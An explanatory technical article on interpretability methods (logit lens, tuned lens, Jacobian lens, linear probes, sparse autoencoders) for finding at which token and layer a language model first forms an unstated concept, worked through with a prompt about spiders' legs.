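# Reading a language model's hidden states token by token to find when a concept first appears

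## What a hidden state at one token can contain

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers, often several dozen for each token in the text. Researchers call these vectors hidden states, or activations. Reading hidden states token by token means going through the text one token at a time and translating the vectors into something a person can understand, such as a ranked list of words, a classifier's score or a sentence. The usual aim is to find where in the text an idea first appears inside the model, especially an idea the text never states.

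A common example is the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which should continue with "8". Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this takes two steps, identifying the spider and then recalling its number of legs, and that the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a guide to one of the reading methods, notes that a Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. If a model takes the first step, its hidden states are therefore the place to look for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found "spider" in their hidden states.

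### Tokens, layers and the output step

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits differ from model to model and can be surprising. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for experiments of this kind, points out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, we treat the spider prompt as eleven tokens, one per word. A token's position is its place in the sequence, so "animal" is at position 7, "webs" at 10 and "is" at 11.

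The model replaces each token with a learned vector, the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. The hidden state at a position is the value of this sum after a given layer.

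Write h(t, l) for the hidden state at position t after layer l. In a slightly simplified version of the formulas that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, layer l computes

m(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Σ a(t, j) · h(j, l−1) · W, summed over all positions j ≤ t

h(t, l) = m(t, l) + F(m(t, l))

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and F is the feedforward network. The attention weights a(t, j) add up to one and set how much position j contributes to position t. The layer computes them by comparing h(t, l−1) with each h(j, l−1). A real layer runs many of these attention operations in parallel and rescales the vectors before the attention and feedforward steps, but these details don't affect what follows. The sum over j is the only term that involves positions other than t.

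In the output step after the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It does this at every position. At "animal", the model already has a full prediction of the next word, but the prediction is unused because the prompt already supplies that word. People who have used these models only through a chat window tend not to expect this, and it confused the philosophy graduate students in Lincroft and colleagues' pilot workshop.

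The hidden states can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4b-pt, the open model in the Hugging Face example, has 34 layers, so the eleven-token prompt gives 374 hidden states. States at the bottom of the grid contain little beyond the identity of each token, and states at the top serve to predict the next token. An inferred idea such as "spider" has to form in the layers between them.

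### What the causal mask implies

The restriction j ≤ t in the sum is the causal mask. It lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at token t cannot depend on any later token.

At every layer l, the hidden state h(t, l) depends only on tokens 1 to t. We can show this by induction on the layers. The embedding h(t, 0) depends only on the token at position t and on t itself. Suppose that after layer l−1 the state at each position j depends only on tokens 1 to j. Layer l computes h(t, l) from the states at positions j ≤ t, so h(t, l) also depends only on tokens 1 to t. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states the result formally for a model's outputs, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) states it for the hidden states.

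Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore have the same hidden states at those tokens. The spider prompt and "The number of legs on the animal that barks is" share their first eight tokens, so the first eight columns of their grids are the same in every layer, apart from rounding in the arithmetic. A reader that returned "spider" at "animal" in the first prompt would have to do the same in the sentence about the dog. Such a readout cannot reflect the webs, which are mentioned later, so at best it reflects a guess based on the opening words.

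Later text cannot change an earlier readout, so an experimenter who wants a question to affect the states within a passage must put it before the passage, where it can change all of them. In one test, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* put two different questions before the same short text. When the question asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the text. When the model only had to supply the next word, they appeared at none, although the word it supplied was an adjective.

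The mask also means that one run of the model over the full text (a forward pass) gives the states at every position, with each column the same as if the text had stopped there. This avoids running the model eleven times on a prompt that grows by one word each time. When the model writes a reply, the new tokens add columns on the right and leave the existing ones unchanged.

Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at position t is computed only from tokens 1 to t. It can still contain a prediction about later text, such as what comes at t+5.

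### Two orders in one grid

Information in the grid moves only to the same or a later position, and only from lower layers to higher ones. The second restriction is easier to overlook. In the formula for layer l, every state on the right-hand side comes from layer l−1. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe this as a limitation of the standard design because the lower layers at a new token cannot access the higher-level states the model has already computed for all the earlier tokens.

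In the table below, X is the state at "webs" after layer 3, and the dots mark the states that can affect it. The table omits the tokens before "that". The state at "spins" after layer 3 has no dot, although "spins" comes earlier in the text.

| Layer | that | spins | webs | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | |
| 3 | | | X | |
| 2 | • | • | • | |
| 1 | • | • | • | |
| 0 (embedding) | • | • | • | |

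Suppose that in a 34-layer model, "spider" first appears at "webs" in layer 20. Attention can first carry it to "is" in layer 21, which leaves fourteen layers to bring "spider" to "is" and turn it into "eight". If "spider" first appeared in layer 33, only one layer would remain. If it first appeared in layer 34, it could not reach "is", because no attention operation reads the states after the last layer. Those states affect only the prediction at "webs", which nobody uses. So a concept that is readable at a prompt token only after the last layer cannot have contributed to the reply, unless that token is the last one in the prompt.

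Token order and layer order do not combine into a single timeline. For example, the state at "webs" after layer 30 and the state at "is" after layer 10 cannot affect each other. If a reader found "spider" in both, the model would have to have assembled the second from states below layer 10 rather than copied it from the first. "First" can therefore mean the earliest token or the lowest layer, and the two need not agree.

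Experiments by Fan and colleagues show how much the layer order limits a model. They had small models follow programs of 100 simple statements that set, raised and lowered the values of three variables. Each update depends on the previous value, so the current value sits one layer higher after every change, until there are no layers left. A standard four-layer model got 33.7% of the answers right, and doubling the layers raised this only to 47.4%. A modified model, in which every later position can read the states of all layers, reached 99.1%.

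According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a standard model can get information from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing out its reasoning. Each token it produces from the last layer at one position becomes the input to the first layer at the next. This passes on little information, because a whole vector is reduced to one token from the vocabulary. It can't happen within a prompt, where the next token is whatever the user wrote.

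Some newer models work differently. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a model that feeds its final hidden state straight back into the first layer without first turning it into a token. In such a model, the layer order no longer holds from one step to the next. Models that run the same layers several times differ less from the usual design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) counts each pass as a further set of "virtual layers", which gives the usual grid of tokens and layers, but with more layers.

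### Three meanings of "represented"

Saying that a hidden state "represents" the spider can mean that information about the spider could in principle be recovered from it, that a particular reader can read that information out, or that the model uses it.

Recoverability is the weakest of these claims, and it holds almost automatically. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, two different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions occupy a set of parameter values with probability zero, and ordinary training does not lead into that set. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. Because the causal mask makes every token the last token of its own prefix, the theorem applies to the final-layer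 state at every token. The final-layer state at "webs" therefore determines the entire text up to "webs" and everything that follows from it, including the spider, but also whether that text has an even number of letters, which the model probably never computed.

In practice, recovery still falls short of what the theorem allows. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at all positions of a layer and works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed state. They leave open how to do this efficiently from a single vector. Słowikowski and Majewski, who also start from the full row of states, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2 with their widest search. These results are mostly a warning for someone who wants to know what a model has inferred, because a powerful enough decoder could rebuild the prompt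 from the states and then infer the spider, even if the model had not.

Whether a concept can be read from a hidden state depends on the reader and the threshold for a hit, so changing either can change the answer even though the model stays the same. Failing to read a concept in a state is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a model continuing a text with fixed line widths broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some running count of characters. The study's reader found no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked the model directly for the length of the line, the reader found numbers at twenty positions.

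Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing the state and watching the output, because use is a causal claim. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes causation in a definition of representation. An internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the printing works but doesn't represent the ink, because nobody navigates by it. The four conditions rightly don't include whether an outside researcher can read the information, since that concerns the researcher's instrument.

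Information can be decodable from a hidden state even when the model hardly relies on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode the number of open brackets from the hidden states, yet deleting the directions that encoded this number hardly affected performance. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further tests suggested that the deleted information does play some part in steering attention, so calling it unused would be a little too strong even here. A model can also use information that decoding methods fail to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning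 Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors inserted into the hidden states steered the output although three different decoding methods had failed to recover the answer.

A model can even use the information in a hidden state for one task but not for another. In the Claude study, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was readable in the hidden states whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French" in those states, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. With the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

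Saying only that a model "represents" something is too vague to check. Below, information is "readable" if a specified reader can extract it, and "used" if intervening on it has changed what the model does.

The first token at which a concept becomes readable shows which words were enough to identify it and which later states could use it. In the spider prompt, the words up to "that" fit any animal. "Spins" narrows the field to spiders, silkworms and a few others, and "webs" settles it. Suppose a reading method first finds "spider" at "webs", in layer 15 of 34. The words through "webs" were then enough to identify the spider, without "is", and every state from layer 16 upwards at "webs" and "is" could have used the result. This doesn't show that any of them did, because attention at "is" can reach the same earlier words, and the model could work out the spider again there. A more sensitive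 method might also have found the concept sooner, at "spins" or in a lower layer.

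## Readers that score single words or concepts

The simplest readers turn a hidden state into scores. Lenses use the model's output step to score every token in the vocabulary. A linear probe gives one score for a concept chosen in advance by a researcher, and a sparse autoencoder scores thousands of features learned from hidden states. All of them work on one position at a time, so a researcher can run them along a text and note where the score for a concept such as "spider" rises.

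### The logit lens

The model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the hidden state h after any earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Softmax turns the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities, and the method requires no fitting.

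Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so reading a token's hidden state after layer 20 of Gemma-3-4b-pt gives the next word the model would predict if layers 21 to 34 added nothing. Hugging Face tried this with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", reading the last position from layer 15 upwards. At first the top words were ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

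The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction from which the output step reads it. This is roughly true in layers near the output and often false in earlier ones. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states diverge as the layers get further apart, that the readouts favour some tokens regardless of the text, and that the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

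A failed readout still produces a ranked list of words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the top words from early layers by how common they are and found that most came from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because there are tens of thousands of those less common tokens, so a lens that picks almost at random will usually pick one of them.

### The tuned lens

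Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023. Their tuned lens gives each layer a matrix A and a constant vector b, and applies both before the output step:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A · h + b))

Training needs only ordinary text. At each position, it adjusts A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so that training begins close to the logit lens.

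The readout at a position predicts, from an early state, what the model will eventually output there. This makes it much more useful for finding how soon the output becomes predictable than for finding unspoken steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a two-step question where the intermediate answer was "Mars" and the final answer was "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" sometimes appeared, but at lower ranks.

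They also found that the tuned lens hardly depended on its input in roughly the first third of the layers. Its matrix A was close to the identity, and removing b made its readouts nearly the same as the logit lens's. So its better predictions at those depths came from b, which is the same for every text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from tuned-lens readouts that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. That may be true, but because the tuned lens is trained to predict the answer, it can also produce the answer from the type of question before the model has computed it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that early tuned-lens readouts favour frequent words, as a constant guess would. It retrained the lens, varying how often frequent words contributed, got the same results, and concluded that the readouts reflect what the early layers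 contain. Removing the constant term b would have tested this more directly.

### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also puts a matrix before the output step, and they get the matrix by measuring how the model responds to small changes.

Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at position t after layer l. The remaining layers carry the change to the final state at t and, through attention, to the final states at later positions. The causal mask rules out any effect on earlier ones. For a small enough δ, the change in the final state at position t' is approximately

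∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t, l) · δ

The fraction is a Jacobian matrix. If each state has d numbers, the matrix has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final state changes per unit change in the j-th number of the hidden state.

This matrix differs for every prompt and every pair of positions. The J-lens averages it:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t, l) over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t' ≥ t

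J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's original training data, to get one matrix J per layer. When J is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. This happens at the last layer, because the state there is already the final state.

In principle, averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to produce words about a concept with its particular use of that concept in the prompt. In the spider prompt, for example, strengthening "spider" at "webs" should make "eight" more likely a word later. In most other texts about spiders, it would not have this effect, but it would often make the word "spider" more likely somewhere later. Averaging keeps the effect on "spider" and dilutes the effect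 on "eight".

Including later positions matters for a similar reason. "Spider" is a poor guess for the word after "webs", where the prompt continues with "is", so a lens that predicts only the next word is unlikely to rank it highly. The J-lens readout at a position is therefore a list of words that the state, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to say now or later, though the model may not say any of them in a particular context.

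A researcher interested in one word doesn't need the full list of word scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines a word's score before softmax as the inner product of the hidden state with a fixed direction for that word, divided by a scale factor. The factor is the same for all words at one position but changes between positions, so comparing inner products across a text without dividing by it can mislead.

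The lens is fitted once for each version of a model. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the matrix doesn't depend on the task, so the same lens works for any later experiment. For every prompt, fitting takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives) for each of the d numbers. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports about eleven hours on a laptop for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 prompts. After that, a readout requires one extra matrix multiplication.

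### A worked example

As an example, a model has hidden states of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. After a middle layer, the state at "webs" is h = (1, 3). The middle layers of this model store "spider" in the second number, but the output step reads it from the first. We leave out normalisation, which here would rescale all three scores equally and not change their order.

Suppose we fit the J-lens on two texts. The Jacobian from text A has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 2), and the one from text B has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, −2). Their average has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), and multiplying it by h gives (3, 0.5). The table shows each word's score under the logit lens, each text's Jacobian alone, and the J-lens.

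| Word | Row of W_U | Logit lens | Text A only | Text B only | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| silk | (0, 1) | 3 | 6.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| is | (1, 1) | 4 | 9.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The logit lens ranks "is" first and "spider" last, but the J-lens ranks "spider" first because the average Jacobian moves the second number to the position the output step uses. Text A's Jacobian alone would have ranked "is" first and "spider" last because of the 2 in its second row. Text B's Jacobian has −2 in the same place, so the two entries cancel in the average. In a real model, the cancellation takes more than two texts and is never complete.

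We can also multiply the row for "spider" by the average Jacobian, which gives the J-lens direction for "spider", (0, 2). Its inner product with h is 6, as in the table. The logit lens uses (2, 0), which is at a right angle to (0, 2), so the cosine between them is zero. A cosine of one would mean they pointed the same way. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the two lenses' directions for the same token rises from near zero at 38% of the depth to about 0.7 at 58%. Between these depths, Gurnee and colleagues most often found concepts with the J-lens that the logit lens missed.

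### Why a Jacobian and not a regression

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a matrix, but the usual argument is that only the tuned lens skips ahead to conclusions the model hasn't yet reached. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it maps a state to the output that normally accompanies it. If states containing "spider" tend to precede answers about eight legs, the matrix will turn "spider" into "eight", even though the layer hasn't computed that yet. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures how the output changes when "spider" becomes very slightly stronger. On this argument, the change is too small to trigger further inference in the later layers, so the result is closer to what the state already contained.

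The argument is plausible, but a mathematical result limits it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) showed that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of a least-squares regression.

Let f(h) be the average final state, over present and later positions, that follows from the hidden state h, and let p(h) be the probability density of h. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

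average of ∂f/∂h = −average of f(h) · (∇ log p(h))ᵀ

For a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, ∇ log p(h) equals −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Σ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the standard formula for the least-squares slope. In this case regression and Jacobian can't differ, whatever the later layers do.

Real hidden states are not normally distributed, so the average Jacobian and the regression slope can differ greatly. Suppose the state is a single number h that is always −1 or 1, like a concept that is either absent or present, and the later layers compute f(h) = h³. The derivative, 3h², equals 3 at both points, so the average Jacobian is 3, but a regression line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1. If h had a standard normal distribution, both values would be 3. The Jacobian measures the effect of a small change at a typical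 state, while the regression slope measures how the output changes from one state to the other.

The tuned lens also differs from a least-squares fit of f because it is trained to match the model's next-word probabilities at the same position. That training alone could cause it to skip ahead. A fairer test of the argument would compare the J-lens with a regression on the average of present and later final states, which is the quantity in the theorem.

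Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions dominate the average in Qwen3-8B. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs had t' equal or close to t, and others involved a few positions that affected, or were affected by, many others. They then refitted the lens on only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. Across six sets of prompts, the count averaged 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens and about 22 for lenses fitted on the strongest 10 or 20% of pairs, though there was no gain on two-step questions. A lens fitted only on pairs with t' = t still averaged 17.1, so on this model the later positions contribute less than the definition suggests.

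### Comparing the lenses on real models

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the model's next word. They picked one position per prompt and checked whether the concept appeared among the lens's top k words at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and large on arithmetic, rhyming poetry, misspellings and multilingual text. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. Intervening along J-lens directions also changed the model's answers more often than intervening along the other lenses' directions.

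The order reverses when the readers are scored on agreement with the model's own next-token probabilities. The tuned lens is best, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network, below even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. That's reasonable, but it means a test of the J-lens has to use concepts the model needs but doesn't output.

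Several smaller reproductions agree with the main finding. *The Jacobian lens* ran the same six sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, scoring each lens between 0 and 1 according to how highly it ranked the right concept. The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six, including 0.78 against 0.43 on misspellings and 0.53 against 0.26 on two-step questions. Both lenses scored close to zero on associations and poetry, so the J-lens's lead on those two sets means very little.

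*JLence*, a code repository, includes a test that prompts Gemma-2-9b for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did so at layer 31. "France" is more informative because "Paris" is the model's output, so it could appear early if the lens skips ahead to the answer.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for correct answers inside the Italian model Minerva-7B and counted an answer as found if it ranked in the top ten. The logit lens missed the answers to four prompts that the J-lens had found. Those answers ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so the two lenses would have agreed on these prompts with a looser cutoff.

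A replication on GPT-2 small and medium got the opposite result. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 prompts not used for fitting. The J-lens gave the better rank in 0 of 11 layers of GPT-2 small and in 1 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where it led by a single rank. This test measures next-token agreement, where the J-lens also does badly on Claude, so it provides little evidence about unspoken concepts.

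The replication's other test is harder to dismiss because it checked the tokens one to five places ahead, which a lens built on later positions should handle well. The J-lens still did worse at every distance. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because refitting on 150 changed nothing, and on Claude ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct, and the models are tiny by current standards. *JLence* found some evidence that size matters. On next-token agreement, the logit lens tied or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the J-lens led in a 7-billion-parameter model, with 11% against 3% at layer 19. However, the J-lens loses again on Claude models, which are far larger than either, at least when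 measured by KL divergence. Nobody has yet run the unspoken-concept tests on GPT-2, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict.

### How common words distort a ranking

In both lenses, GPT-2's output step adds a constant to each token's score, and this constant tends to be larger for more common tokens (its correlation with log frequency is 0.66). Common tokens therefore rank high even before the hidden state contributes anything. When the GPT-2 replication subtracted the constant, the median rank of the right token in the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still outperformed the J-lens everywhere, but most of its apparent accuracy in that layer had come from word frequency.

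Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero made the J-lens appear to win, with a lead in 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Real text contains many commas, so a lens that always returns commas gets a fairly good average rank.

For a token-by-token reading, this means looking at the words themselves as well as the rank of the word one hopes to find. A word that ranks high at the token "webs" is informative only if it doesn't rank equally high in unrelated texts.

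### Where lens readouts run out

In roughly the first third of the layers, all three lenses give mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-lens fails there or there is nothing yet to read. Yan and colleagues' mathematics somewhat supports the first explanation. Replacing the later layers with a matrix ignores their curvature, and replacing the best slope with an average Jacobian adds an error when states aren't normally distributed. On Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with a layer's distance from the output.

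One attempted repair, the R-lens, changes the derivative by treating certain factors in the normalisation and feedforward steps as constants during the backward pass. The model's output stays the same. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for eight models, describes the R-lens's early-layer readouts as cleaner.

The J-lens has a different problem in the last few layers, where, like the logit lens, it mostly returns the word that comes next. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, and read the state in the middle of the word "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, but in the final ones it was replaced by "edly", the rest of the word being copied. They place the useful range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92% of the depth. *U-Space* always reads at two-thirds of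 the depth, for example at layer 40 of 60.

A lens has one direction per token, but many concepts take more than one token. When Claude was working with "photosynthesis", the closest token the J-lens returned was "phot", and "blackmail" came out as "black". A person might recognise these fragments, but an automatic search for "photosynthesis" would find nothing. Several tokens can also express the same concept. In Hugging Face's Gemma example, the J-lens ranked the plural "Spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, well before the logit lens showed anything similar. *JLence* found the Chinese word for Paris in late layers. Anyone searching for a concept therefore has to decide beforehand which capitalisations, plurals and translations count.

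The choice of words to score can greatly affect how well a reader predicts what a model will write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores to predict whether a model would write a certain marker in its reply. The median AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) over four sets of prompts was 0.53 with a readout taken from Anthropic's work and 0.72 with an extended word list, using the same lens at the same position.

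To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally come. The average hidden state at the end of these passages, compared with the average for all other words, gives the word's direction. The lens works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer. This is unsurprising because all its examples are cases where the model is about to output the word.

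Lens readouts are also lists of words without grammar, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the state contains "spiders have eight legs" or three separate ideas. Some lists make no sense.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier for one property. It multiplies the hidden state by a vector of weights w, adds a constant c and turns the result into a probability:

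probe(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

Training requires labelled examples. To detect spiders, a researcher might collect a few hundred sentences that describe a spider without naming it and as many that describe other animals. The researcher then records the hidden state at a chosen position and layer in each sentence, and fits w and c so that the probe separates the two groups. The probe's output at a position estimates how likely a state like that one is to have come from the spider group.

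*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probes to 2016 to 2019, when researchers used them to catalogue what language models encode, from word classes to sentence length. Unlike a lens, a probe can detect such a property even if the vocabulary has no name for it or the hidden state doesn't dispose the model to say anything. In the line-width experiment on Claude, for example, where the J-lens found no numbers, a probe trained on states labelled with the true character count could test for the count directly.

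Lenses may miss a great deal. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt Claude's hidden states from the few J-lens directions active at each position, these directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions achieved. A blank lens readout therefore leaves most of the vector unexamined, although this doesn't mean that 90% of the content is missing, because variance isn't the same as information.

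However, a probe can learn any difference between the two groups it is trained on. If the spider sentences mention ceilings and corners more often, the probe may detect those instead. Researchers use control tasks to check for this. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, as with the bracket-closing models.

A probe trained at the last token of a sentence can fail at other positions, because the model may store the same information there in a different form. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models store the same fact about a person in different "slots", depending on whether the text is currently about that person or mentioned them earlier. Suppose a state has two numbers, the first for the current slot and the second for the earlier slot. A probe with w = (1, 0) responds fully to (1, 0) and not at all to (0, 1), although both states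 contain the fact. Applied at every token, this probe would stop detecting the fact as soon as the topic changed.

The constant c can also fail at other positions, because it marks the boundary between the groups at the training position. If the typical state at another position lies further along w for unrelated reasons, the probe will detect spiders there even when the concept is absent.

A possible remedy is to train the probe on all positions together, which requires a label for each position. If every token in "the animal that spins webs" is labelled "spider", the training data include "the" and "animal", which the causal mask prevents "webs" from affecting. The probe can fit those examples only by using chance features of the opening words, which makes it harder to tell where the concept first appears. Labelling only the tokens from "webs" onwards avoids this, but it builds the researcher's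 assumption about where the concept should appear into the probe.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested both probes and the J-lens at several places in a conversation and found that both performed best at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. So a lens is more reliable at some positions than others, even though it doesn't need labels from any of them.

### Sparse autoencoder features

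A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of features from unlabelled hidden states. In its basic form it has two steps:

a = max(0, E · h + e)

ĥ = D · a + g

The first step turns the state h into a much longer list a of feature activations, with negative values set to zero. The second step approximates the state as a sum of the columns of D, each multiplied by its activation. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. E, e, D and g are learned. Training penalises the squared distance between h and ĥ. It also penalises the total of the activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

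The autoencoder returns a short list of active features and their strengths at each position. Ideally, for the spider prompt, one feature would be inactive up to "spins" and become active at "webs". The user doesn't have to specify spiders beforehand, and a feature can represent something with no one-word name, such as a writing style or a position in a list.

The autoencoder's features have no names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model write the description. *SCOPE* (2025) applies the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction to list the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. This is the same method as the logit lens and has the same weakness in early layers. If a feature's name is wrong, the readout is wrong at every position, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the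 states well.

Training is also expensive, since each layer requires a large collection of hidden states. Hugging Face notes that the cost of training full sets of autoencoders has been a barrier outside large laboratories. By mid-2024 researchers had trained autoencoders for models with billions of parameters, and many people now use published ones instead of training their own.

The known faults of these dictionaries affect the search for a concept's first appearance. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicates, features that change when training starts from a different random seed, and "absorption and splitting". In splitting, one concept becomes several narrower features, perhaps one for house spiders and another for spiders in comics. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so the general feature does not activate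 in those cases. A researcher who tracks only the feature labelled "spider" could therefore see it first activate several tokens after the model had identified the animal. Tracking a group of related features reduces this risk, but the researcher must again decide which features belong in the group.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features point in directions that a few J-lens directions can reproduce. The rest largely handled grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking a token's position in the text. For an unspoken noun like "spider", the J-lens is the easier place to start. An autoencoder or a probe becomes worth the effort when the concept has no single token or the lens shows nothing.

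### Costs and coverage

| Reader | Cost of fitting | Labels | Vocabulary | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | Single tokens | Mainly later ones; fails on some models |
| Tuned lens | One trained map per layer | None | Single tokens | All, but early readouts may be constant guesses and later ones skip to the output |
| J-lens | One averaged matrix per layer; about 11 hours on a laptop for a 0.8-billion-parameter model | None | Single tokens | From about a third of the depth; the last few show the next token |
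| Linear probe | A small training run per concept and layer | Examples with and without the concept | One chosen concept, with or without a name | Any layer with labelled states |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large training run per layer | None for training; features need naming afterwards | Thousands of learned features | Any layer with a trained dictionary |

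## Readers that answer in sentences

Lenses return only lists of words. Language models can write whole sentences, so researchers have tried having one describe a hidden state. To do this, they can overwrite one of the model's input vectors with a hidden state from a different run, and the model processes it as if it were a piece of text.

### Patching a state into another prompt

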